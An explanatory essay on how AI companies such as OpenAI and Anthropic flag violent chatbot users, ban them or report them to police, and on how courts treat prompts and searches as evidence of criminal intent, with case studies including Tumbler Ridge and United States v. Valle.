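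A correct report can interrupt a plan. In Florida, a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details of the places she went. OpenAI reported him, and police arrested him. He received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

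### Why the threshold should depend on the action

A company can weigh the two kinds of error with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is planning violence, B the harm that an action would prevent if they are, and C the cost of the action if they aren't. The action is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The probability of violence depends on the base rate as well as the detector's score, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean a 99% chance of violence.

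The next table applies the rule to three actions. The values are again invented, and one unit is the nuisance of getting an overly cautious answer to a harmless question:

| Action | Cost if the user is harmless (C) | Harm prevented if they aren't (B) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a more cautious answer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ban the account | 300 | 2,000 | 13% |
| Report the user to the police | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% |

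A ban prevents only a little more harm than a cautious answer because the user can switch to another chatbot. A police report can prevent much more, but a mistaken one can seriously harm the user. OpenAI told the New York Times that it worried about unfounded reports because an interrogation can be distressing.

With these values, the first flag in the billion-user example (p of about 1%) justifies a more cautious answer but not a ban or a police report. The second signal (p of 47%) also justifies a ban and a police report. The first flag might also justify a human review. This would intrude on the privacy of about a million people, but it is feasible, since at five minutes per user it would take about 84,000 hours, or a year's work for about 42 people.

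The type of harm matters too. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI doesn't automatically refer users at risk of self-harm to the police, but it may refer a user when a reviewer finds an imminent threat to somebody else. One justification for the difference is that a police visit could make a suicidal person's crisis worse, and fear of a visit could stop others from asking for help.

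Someone who values a prevented massacre at far more than 10,000 units could object that the police threshold is much too high. If B were 1,000,000, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and the company should report all of the roughly one million users the detector flags.

Police can't investigate a million people properly. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned in the New York Times article that more reports might overwhelm them. Suppose they have time for 10,000 investigations. If they choose at random from everyone the detector flags, they will reach about 98 planners. If the company reports only the users who also show the second signal, they will reach about 4,700. So even someone who cares only about preventing attacks has a reason to want few false positives.

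## How do AI companies decide whom to ban or report to the police?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use software to find worrying conversations, and employees decide what to do about the most serious ones. Calling the police requires much more evidence than answering cautiously, but neither company has published how likely violence must be before it does either. Their rules use terms such as "credible" and "reasonably necessary", and a reviewer has to decide whether a particular conversation fits them.

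### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

OpenAI described its procedure in a policy statement of 28 April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It has roughly five steps:

1. Software searches what users write and do for signs of a violation. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.
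2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, finds a violation or passes the case on for closer review.
4. If the case has signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using "structured criteria".
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

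A ban doesn't require the last two steps. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI doesn't tell anyone else, including the police, about most bans for violence.

OpenAI uses human reviewers partly because software may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". For example, if a tenant asks how fast a fire would spread through her building, a reviewer may find that she described scorch marks around her electrical sockets earlier in the conversation, which suggests she is worried about the wiring. If she never mentioned the sockets, the reviewer has no more evidence of her reasons than the software had.

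On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced some milder measures, which it said would start to roll out within weeks. The table combines them with the rules from April, using the account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026):

| Action | Published condition |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers more cautiously | Recent chats show warning signs of possible violence |
| ChatGPT ends the chat | The user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone |
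| OpenAI may pause the account | ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason |
| OpenAI bans the account | The user has broken the rules on violence |
| OpenAI tells the police | There is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |

A novelist whose murder scene keeps setting off the software could lose several chats, and then her account, to a single misreading.

Some of the new limits don't depend on intent at all. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". It won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. This makes ChatGPT less useful to historians, but OpenAI doesn't have to guess which users are planning a copycat attack. OpenAI is also restricting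 practical information about weapons for users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can prove their age through an outside company.

OpenAI hasn't defined "warning signs" or said how many chats it has ended or how many accounts it has paused or banned. Its April statement also leaves out the structured criteria. Quartz (2026) reports that Florida prosecutors demanded all of OpenAI's internal policies and training materials on users' threats that month, as part of a criminal investigation into the company. Those documents would show much more about how reviewers decide than the public statements.

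### What Anthropic has published

The clearest description of Anthropic's procedure comes from police investigators rather than the company. In October 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) summarised their arrest report on a woman who had allegedly threatened a sheriff's office. The investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that the woman's statements were severe enough to go to human review.

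The version of Anthropic's privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026 allows the company to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

Anthropic's wording covers more than OpenAI's. The harm doesn't have to be imminent, it can be damage to property, and "any person" could include the user. But the policy only describes when Anthropic may report someone, while OpenAI's statement describes its actual practice. Read literally, the clause might allow Anthropic to report a man who planned to burn his neighbour's empty car next year. Anthropic's reviewers probably apply a stricter test, but neither the clause nor the arrest report describes it.

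Anthropic publishes more about organised misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which gives no criterion for reporting an individual.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge attack

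On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier and hadn't told the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's software detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether the company should report the case to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it to the police because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

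OpenAI staff debated whether to contact Canadian police about a suspected shooter's chats describing gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Fernholz (2026) in *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*. Roughly a dozen people examined the chats, and several urged their supervisors to contact the police, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Declined to Alert Police After ChatGPT Flagged Suspect’s Violent Plans*. O'Leary doesn't mention the debate.

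The threshold required the planning to be both credible and imminent. An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, even if the attacker has already decided on it. A company that requires imminence will therefore miss people who plan early, unless it reviews them again later. A ban makes a second review less likely, because the company can no longer see what the person writes.

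OpenAI also missed a second account belonging to the attacker. It has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't describe what was in the account or when the attacker used it. Wilkins writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. If that is right, some of the planning may have been on the account that nobody at OpenAI was reviewing.

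O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible". It may now refer a user who hasn't discussed an attack's target, means and timing, if there could still be a risk of imminent violence. She wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary says this account would now qualify, but says so knowing that its owner went on to kill eight people, and gives no figure for how many other accounts would qualify. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the new criteria would have singled out the attacker or just led to many more referrals. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts that summer for describing violence, and 300 of them would meet the new criteria. The police would then have had 300 names, most presumably belonging to people who never attacked anyone, and no obvious reason to start with the attacker's.

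O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of that work probably came before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force by the time of the attack, rechecking accounts banned under the old ones might have brought this account back to a reviewer. She doesn't mention any such review.

OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of people who return after a ban, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses. The direct contacts could save time, because in several known cases abroad, including one in Strasbourg, the warning reached local authorities through the FBI.

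### What the referral figures show

OpenAI's published wording became firmer over time. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, reviewers could report a user they judged to be an imminent threat to others. By April 2026, OpenAI said that it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible. According to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported four days after that statement that employees had raised alarms about violent threats the company wasn't passing on.

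OpenAI gave the first count in the October post, writing that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September 2026 and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. ChatGPT reportedly has roughly 800 million weekly users, so that is about one referral for every four million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If the number rises next year, the cause could be an increase in violent users, looser criteria, better software or more people using ChatGPT.

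The post linked to news reports of two cases. One involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and the other was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, apparently that of a man who had threatened his former girlfriend. Neither seems to belong to the quarter OpenAI was counting. Police in Florida arrested the man in May. The Brazilian left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was detained around 20 June. If these dates are right, both referrals must have come before July, and there is no published example of the 200 or so referrals in the third quarter.

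OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The report is supposed to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of people at each stage, from flag to referral, and what the police found.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the number of violence referrals. The page also counts government demands for data, but not violence referrals.

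Part of the difference is legal, because US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. The decision is also often simpler, because an abuse image can be illegal whatever the user meant to do with it, while a violent message usually matters because of what it suggests might happen. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a new tool for detecting this material and measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. Better detection could well raise the number of reports without any rise in abuse.

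### What happened to some of the people reported

The Florida man, then a 25-year-old financial analyst, told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he described waiting for her in a gym car park and shooting her and then himself if she rejected him. OpenAI reviewed the chats and told the FBI, which passed the case to Florida authorities.

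Berrien, in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, reports that OpenAI handed over two months of messages. A deputy who read them concluded that they showed a pattern of rehearsal and planning, more than "vague emotional outbursts". The man had also been harassing the woman directly. After she blocked him, he sent her explicit messages from other numbers, once texting her just the name of her gym while she was inside. Deputies arrested him in May on charges that included aggravated stalking and written threats to kill.

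He pleaded guilty under a deal that the woman had approved, and on 13 August the judge withheld a formal conviction and put him on probation. His lawyer called the episode a mental health crisis and told the court that he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun.

If the lawyer is right, the chats were inaccurate about the means, but they did reflect a real danger to the woman. A man who knew where she exercised was sending her threats. The harassment outside the chats is the best evidence that OpenAI's referral was justified, though it doesn't show that he would have killed her. The deadline he had set passed at least a month before his arrest without him carrying out the threat.

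There is less public evidence from outside the chat in the case of the Florida woman, who reportedly used Claude like a diary. She allegedly wrote the threat to Claude on 26 September 2026 and added the next day that she had a new gun. By 30 September, deputies had arrested her at home without incident and prosecutors had filed a felony charge. Constantin doesn't report whether deputies found a gun. The court set her arraignment, where defendants enter a plea, for 2 November.

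The message about a gun would worry any reviewer, and waiting to find out whether it was true could have been disastrous. But even a conviction wouldn't show that Anthropic had prevented an attack. The charge concerns written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, so the trial wouldn't determine whether an attack would have happened in October.

Over two months, the man in the Brazilian case allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt, and now wears an electronic bracelet and is banned from approaching his son. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Berrien reports the same omission in the Florida man's case.

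The missing replies could be important. Chatbots make suggestions, and users often go along with them. If a man writes "yes, and then what?", an investigator needs to know whether he was encouraging a plan he had brought up himself or responding to a story the chatbot was telling. Some messages, such as the Florida man's statement that he would kill her, are clear enough on their own, but others aren't. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read the surrounding conversation before they refer someone, and the police need it just as much.

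### Why these cases can't give a success rate

We can't conclude from the known cases that referrals usually work, because they aren't a fair sample of the 200 or more referrals. OpenAI chose the two in its post, and journalists hear about arrests and court hearings. If officers visit someone, decide that he was writing a screenplay and leave, nobody may write about it.

Suppose that of 200 referrals, the police find a serious plan behind 20 and a false alarm behind 120, and reach no conclusion about the other 60. Newspapers cover ten of the serious plans and one false alarm. A reader who counts news stories would conclude that 91% of referrals are right (10 of 11), but the police confirmed only 10% (20 of 200). A civil-liberties lawyer whose clients are mostly people reported by mistake could conclude that nearly all of the same 200 referrals were mistakes.

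Known cases of missed threats are selected differently. The public learned about the June 2025 decision because the user later killed people. For every such case, there may be hundreds in which reviewers decided against a referral and nothing happened, and nobody counts those as successes.

Even with a complete list of outcomes, it would be hard to tell whether referrals prevent violence. If someone never attacks anybody after a police visit, the visit may have stopped him, or he may never have intended to attack. One way to measure the effect would be to compare the accounts that reviewers only just decided to refer with those they only just decided not to. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a difference in later violence would probably be due to the referrals. But violence is so rare that the comparison might need many years of data, and somebody outside the company would have to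 link accounts to police records, which is itself a serious intrusion.

### Should the law require companies to report?

When AI Law Wiki described the employees' complaints in May 2026, it noted that chatbot companies had no clear legal obligation to report planned violence. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore report people under rules they wrote themselves and can change. AI Law Wiki suggested that the story might lead Congress to take an interest sooner.

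OpenAI's commitments to Canada are also voluntary. Two days after meeting the ministers responsible for AI, public safety, justice and culture, it agreed to work with the government on its referral criteria and on transparency about its reporting. It also offered to help develop best practices for the industry. The ministers had asked for the direct police contacts, which OpenAI promised in a letter without being legally required to.

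In 2021, Canada's federal government consulted on rules for social media. One option would have required services to notify the police about content that suggested an imminent risk of serious harm. Privacy advocates and academics objected that companies would report too much. The online harms bill that followed in 2024, Bill C-63, did not include a general duty to notify the police, and it lapsed in January 2025. Neither the 2021 proposal nor the bill was designed for private conversations with a chatbot.

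Supporters of a duty to report often compare chatbots to therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and released him, but nobody warned the woman. About two months later, he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

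Like a therapist, an AI company may be the only one that knows about a threat, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. But a therapist has met the patient, can ask what he meant, and has perhaps a few dozen patients to think about. An OpenAI reviewer has a transcript from a stranger, who may be writing a novel. The therapist's duty is also to protect a particular victim, and a company often couldn't identify one. Telling the police may not be enough either. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist told campus police, who briefly detained the patient and released him, and he later killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

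Canadian law has a closer parallel to OpenAI's threshold. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist hired by a dangerous man's lawyer to disclose his confidential assessment of the man. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. The decision permits disclosure but does not require it, and AI companies are in roughly the same position now.

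Civil-liberties critics think that companies already report too freely. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong prompted by a change to that policy in July 2026, argues that the only conversation a company can't disclose is "the one it never receives", and recommends running models locally. Few people will do that, but those with something to hide have more reason to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also favoured confidentiality. In 2025 he wanted a policy that would let him assure users that the government would never see their conversations, according to The Daily Wire's *Criminal Investigation Targets ChatGPT After What Gunman Did With AI*. He couldn't give that assurance if OpenAI had a duty to report users.

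A legal duty to report threats could also distort companies' decisions. If the law punished a company for each threat it failed to report but not for reporting harmless people, its safest legal choice would be to report almost everyone its software flagged, which would burden those users and the police. If the duty applied only to threats a company had found, companies could avoid it by searching less. Requiring them to search would raise constitutional problems in the United States, because courts might then treat their searches as government searches. The law on child abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search.

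Lawsuits may create a duty before any legislature does. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the family of a victim critically wounded in British Columbia has sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reports that a woman in California has also sued, claiming that OpenAI failed to warn the people named in her alleged stalker's chats. The duty she alleges is close to the one in *Tarasoff*, because the chats allegedly identified the potential victims.

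A third lawsuit concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Any student might ask that question for innocent reasons, so the claim is much stronger if other messages made the accused man's purpose clear.

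The effect of a reporting law would depend largely on who decides whether a threat is serious enough. A law requiring companies to report users whom their own reviewers judged to be a credible and imminent threat wouldn't have required a report before Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had concluded that the account didn't meet that test. A law modelled on *Tarasoff* would also cover threats that a company should have recognised. A court could then have considered whether the reviewers who wanted to call the police were right, but it would have known how the case ended.

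## What must a prosecutor prove, and what can a prompt prove?

A company can ban a user because its reviewers suspect a violent plan, but to convict that user, a prosecutor must prove every element of a particular crime beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a state of mind. How much a prompt proves depends on the charge, because the same prompt can be strong evidence of one state of mind and weak evidence of another.

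### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Many American states have drawn on the definitions in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges.

Suppose the owner of a failing restaurant asks a chatbot, "Would a fire in my kitchen reach the flat upstairs?" The chatbot answers that it could well do so within minutes. A week later he sets fire to the kitchen for the insurance money, and the smoke kills the tenant upstairs. The table applies three of the Code's states of mind to the death:

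| State of mind | What the prosecutor must prove | What the exchange shows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Killing the tenant was his conscious object | Very little, since he wanted the money and may have hoped the tenant was out |
| Knowledge | He was aware that the fire was practically certain to kill | Not enough, because "could well" is far from certain |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, which was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave | A great deal, because he had asked about the danger and received a warning |

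The exchange undermines his easiest defence to recklessness, that he never thought of the danger to the flat. The prosecutor would still want to show that he read the answer, and a follow-up question he asked the AI about it would do that.

A different answer from the chatbot could change the result even if his prompt stayed the same. If the chatbot had told him that a fire would almost certainly kill anyone asleep upstairs, and he knew the tenant was asleep, the record would support a finding of knowledge. Proving purpose would take more evidence, such as a question about how to stop the tenant getting out. The prompt could also help the defence. He might have asked because he didn't want to hurt anyone, and then waited until he thought the tenant had left for work.

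People often attach conditions to their plans. The Florida man OpenAI reported had told ChatGPT he would shoot his former girlfriend if she rejected him. Under the Code, a conditional purpose normally still counts as a purpose, so the condition would be a weak defence.

### When is a prompt part of an attempt?

If police arrest the restaurant owner before he lights anything, prosecutors may charge him with attempted arson. They must then prove that he intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. Following the intended victim, scouting the place and bringing materials to the scene can all qualify. Federal courts use a similar test.

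The owner's question about the flat isn't a substantial step, because it gives him nothing he needs to start a fire, and an owner worried about an old fryer might ask it too. Buying petrol brings him closer, though most people buy it for their cars. Pouring it over the kitchen floor at night would clearly be a substantial step, and his question would then help to show why he bought the petrol. In most attempt cases, a prompt is more useful as evidence of intent than as the substantial step.

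In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), the Seventh Circuit overturned a man's conviction for attempting to induce a minor to engage in sexual activity. He had talked about sex online with an officer posing as a 14-year-old girl and sent her a sexual video, but had made no definite plan to meet her. An attempt requires a substantial step toward the crime, and Judge Richard Posner reasoned that this requirement would disappear if talk alone could satisfy it. He also thought the man might have wanted only the satisfaction of talking. His reasoning applies even more strongly to someone who talks only to a chatbot, because there is no victim to persuade.

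A prompt to an AI agent can do more, because the agent can act on it. If the owner tells an agent to raise his insurance cover and have petrol delivered to the kitchen, the effect is much the same as if he had done those things himself. The Code's examples of substantial steps include soliciting an "innocent agent" to carry out part of the crime. Its drafters had human helpers in mind, but a court could reasonably treat the software as the owner's tool.

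For some crimes, generating the output is the offence. The production count that survived in the Anderegg case concerns the making of obscene images, whatever the defendant later did with them. Federal law also makes it a crime to produce a template or computer file for making false identity documents, if the person intends it to be used that way. A forger who asks for a driving licence template could commit this offence as soon as he receives a usable file, while a film's props department could receive the same file without that intent.

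A person who asks for an illegal image has done everything he needs to do once he submits the prompt, so a prosecutor could argue that the request is an attempt even if the model refuses it, much like pulling the trigger of a gun that jams. If the model refused to answer the restaurant owner's question about how fires spread, the owner would still have many steps to take before committing arson.

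### Which prompts may a jury see?

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an image model in March for a picture of a restaurant in flames with customers running out. In September his restaurant burns down, and he denies setting the fire. In federal court, the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023) would govern whether prosecutors could show the jury his request, and many states have similar rules.

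Prosecutors first have to authenticate the record, which under Rule 901 means producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. Since December 2017 they have often been able to do this with a written certificate instead of a witness. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that one new provision covers records that an electronic system generates, such as an app's data, and another covers copies taken from a device. An AI company could certify that its server received the prompt from the owner's account at 9.14 p.m. on 3 March, but the certificate wouldn't prove that the owner typed it. Prosecutors might try to prove that with the location of his phone, or with other messages in the chat that only he could have written.

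The request must also be relevant, which is a low bar. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The drafters' notes quote an old saying among evidence scholars, "A brick is not a wall," meaning that a single piece of evidence doesn't have to prove the whole case. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 meets this standard. If 3% of arsonists and 2% of other people had asked for a picture of a burning building, the ratio would be 1.5 and the request would be relevant, although it would barely change the odds.

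Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The notes define unfair prejudice as an "undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. A picture of terrified customers could easily have that effect. The judge can consider whether an instruction to the jury would reduce the danger and whether prosecutors can prove the same point with other evidence. She might let jurors read the prompt without seeing the picture, since the expressions on the customers' faces came from the model, not the owner.

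In the Palisades fire case, the judge barred AI images of a burning city that the defendant had allegedly made months earlier, the Associated Press (2026) reported. But jurors saw some of his ChatGPT queries, according to *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026).

Georgia's rule on prejudice resembles the federal one. In *Baker v. The State*, a murder case, Warren (2024) held on appeal that the trial judge had abused his discretion by letting jurors see part of a rap video. Violent lyrics and pictures raise a similar problem, because people make both for entertainment.

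In the other case, a father left his 22-month-old son in a hot car, where the boy died. *Harris v. State* (Nahmias, 2022) opens with the central question of what the father was thinking when he left the vehicle. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to be free to pursue sexual relationships, and they showed jurors extensive evidence about his sexual messages. All the judges agreed there was enough evidence to convict him, according to the Associated Press' *Murder conviction overturned in Georgia hot car death case* (2022). The majority still overturned the murder conviction because jurors had seen "extremely and unfairly prejudicial" evidence. Prosecutors decided against a retrial and said the ruling prevented them from using crucial evidence of motive, according to Darnell's *Justin Ross Harris will not be retried in son's hot car-related death*. Prosecutors who offer every disturbing prompt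 in a defendant's account similarly risk having a conviction overturned.

### Character and the exception for intent

Rule 404(b) bars prosecutors from using a person's other acts to argue that he has a certain character and acted in keeping with it. It covers any "crime, wrong, or act", so it can apply to the March request even if the request was legal. Prosecutors couldn't argue that the picture shows the owner is the sort of man who loves fire and therefore lit this one. They may offer the request to prove something else, such as motive, intent, preparation, plan, knowledge or identity.

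Whether there is another purpose depends on the details of the request. A request for a generic burning restaurant is weak evidence of a plan. If the owner had uploaded a photo of his own kitchen and asked for flames starting behind the fryer, and investigators later found petrol there, prosecutors could use the request as evidence of a plan without relying on his character. The six-month gap would weaken the argument, but a match that specific would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

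Courts can easily apply the exception so broadly that the rule has little effect. *Character Assassination* (Capra and Richter, 2018) describes a pattern in federal drug trials. Prosecutors introduce an old conviction to show "knowledge" and "intent", jurors conclude that the defendant did it again because he had done it before, and the appeals court approves in a few lines. Prosecutors could use old prompts the same way. Since December 2020, they have had to give written notice before trial of the permitted purpose and the reasoning that supports it. A prosecutor would find it difficult to write that reasoning for the generic picture without relying on the owner's character.

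The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered fiction as evidence of intent in *United States v. Curtin* (2007). A man had travelled to Las Vegas to meet someone he knew from a chat room, who was really a detective posing as a 14-year-old girl. He said he had expected an adult playing a role. Prosecutors showed jurors stories about sex with children, which they had found on a handheld computer he was carrying. The court held that such stories could be admissible to prove intent, but it reversed the conviction because the trial judge hadn't read all of them before admitting them. A judge ruling on a chat log might likewise need to read every prompt that prosecutors want to use, even if there are thousands.

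If prosecutors show only the user's half of a conversation, Rule 106 allows the defendant to require the introduction of any other part that jurors should in fairness consider at the same time. The restaurant owner might use this rule to show that the chatbot had suggested the running customers.

### United States v. Valle

A record full of violence may not prove intent, even if jurors see all of it. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, spent his nights on a fetish website discussing how he would kidnap, torture and eat women he knew. He sent other users photographs of the women, including his wife. She found the messages in 2012 after installing spyware on their laptop, and contacted the federal authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. After Valle had spent 20 months in custody, the trial judge threw out that verdict in *United States v. Valle*. A divided Second Circuit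 upheld the decision in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015).

Valle had corresponded with 24 people on the site. Investigators classed his conversations with 21 of them as fantasy and those with the other three as real. The lead FBI agent testified that the real conversations contained names, dates and activities that somebody would use in an actual crime, and that people in the fantasy ones had said they were fantasising. Prosecutors showed the jury about 40 of the thousands of messages the agent had reviewed.

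The judges compared the two groups and found no material difference. Both contained real photographs, planned dates, haggling over a kidnapping fee, talk of chloroform and claims that Valle had watched the women. Many of the fantasy conversations didn't mention fantasy. One July evening, Valle discussed kidnapping a woman in a supposedly real chat and, an hour later, kidnapping the same woman in a supposedly imaginary one.

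The 21 other conversations worked as a control group. If a detail such as a price or a date appears as often in fantasies as in suspected plots, its likelihood ratio is about 1, however alarming it sounds. An investigator who read only the 40 messages could not have made this comparison.

The supposedly real plans also made little sense. Valle had agreed to abduct one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio on the same day that he was to lure his wife to India or Pakistan. The date passed, and the participants moved on to other women. He described a human-sized oven and a remote cabin that he didn't own. He never learned his correspondents' real names, and none of them tried to speak by phone or meet.

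The prosecution's best evidence came from July 2012. Valle sent a man in England a document about abducting a former college classmate, with a target date in September and a list of materials. On 20 July he searched for "how to kidnap someone" and how to use chloroform. Two days later he had lunch with the classmate in Maryland.

That sequence looks damning only if one leaves out the rest of the record. Valle regularly saw this friend on trips to Maryland, and his wife and baby daughter came to the lunch. The document gave a false surname and date of birth for the friend. When the Englishman asked for her address, Valle said he wasn't sure of it, although she had apparently given it to him in January. Nothing showed that he had obtained any of the materials on the list. The two men stopped writing for a month, and the September date passed without comment.

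The court accepted that the searches can be relevant to intent, but wrote that interest "does not by itself prove intent". It also applied the rule that a reasonable jury must have a reasonable doubt if the evidence, even when read in the prosecution's favour, supports guilt and innocence equally or nearly equally. One of the three judges dissented. Like the prosecutors, he thought the evidence about the classmate was enough for a jury to convict.

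If Valle had written only to a chatbot, he couldn't have been guilty of conspiracy, because in the Second Circuit a conspiracy needs at least two people who genuinely agree. Prosecutors would have had to prove an attempt or some other offence, and an attempt requires a substantial step, which was missing in his case.

### Why search histories helped to convict other people

Searches have been much more persuasive in murder trials. Malkin mentions a New Jersey nurse accused of murdering her husband, whose searches included "How to commit murder". The searches in that case, *State v. McGuire*, also covered poisons and gun laws. She bought a revolver two days before her husband disappeared in 2004, and police later identified his body, with gunshot wounds, in suitcases in Chesapeake Bay. A jury convicted her in 2007. In North Carolina in 2005, a jury convicted Robert Petrick of murdering his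 wife, whose body was found in a lake. Prosecutors told jurors that he had searched for "neck", "snap" and "break" and had looked up information about the lake.

Valle's searches were as explicit as those in the murder cases. But in those cases somebody had died, so jurors were deciding who did it and whether the killer had planned it, and they could compare the searches with known facts such as a purchase or where a body lay. In Valle's case no kidnapping had taken place, and his searches matched his fantasies at least as well as they matched anything he did.

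Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that half of would-be murderers search for how to commit a murder, and that one in 1,000 innocent people does. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500. The prior odds that a random internet user is planning a murder might be 1 to 1,000,000, and the search would raise them only to 1 to 2,000. Now suppose that a man has been shot, and that the other evidence puts the odds that his wife did it at 1 to 4. If she made the same search, the odds rise to 125 to 1.

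The second figure holds only if she made the search and innocent wives search for murder methods as rarely as everyone else. A search for how to hide a body, if made after the death, may show only that the person wanted to conceal it.

### How England and Wales differ

English law sets a stricter test for attempts. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, the defendant must intend the crime and do something "more than merely preparatory" to it. In *R v Geddes* (1996), staff found a man trespassing in a school's lavatory block. He left behind a bag containing a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil. An American court could well have treated the same conduct as a substantial step, since he had brought materials to the place where he seemed to be planning to commit the crime.

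Parliament has filled some of the gap with offences that cover preparation directly. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, the restaurant owner would commit a crime if he kept petrol intending to use it to burn his own property in a way he knew was likely to endanger someone's life. Almost anyone may keep a can of petrol, so the case would depend on his state of mind. His question about the flat upstairs could be the main evidence of what he knew.

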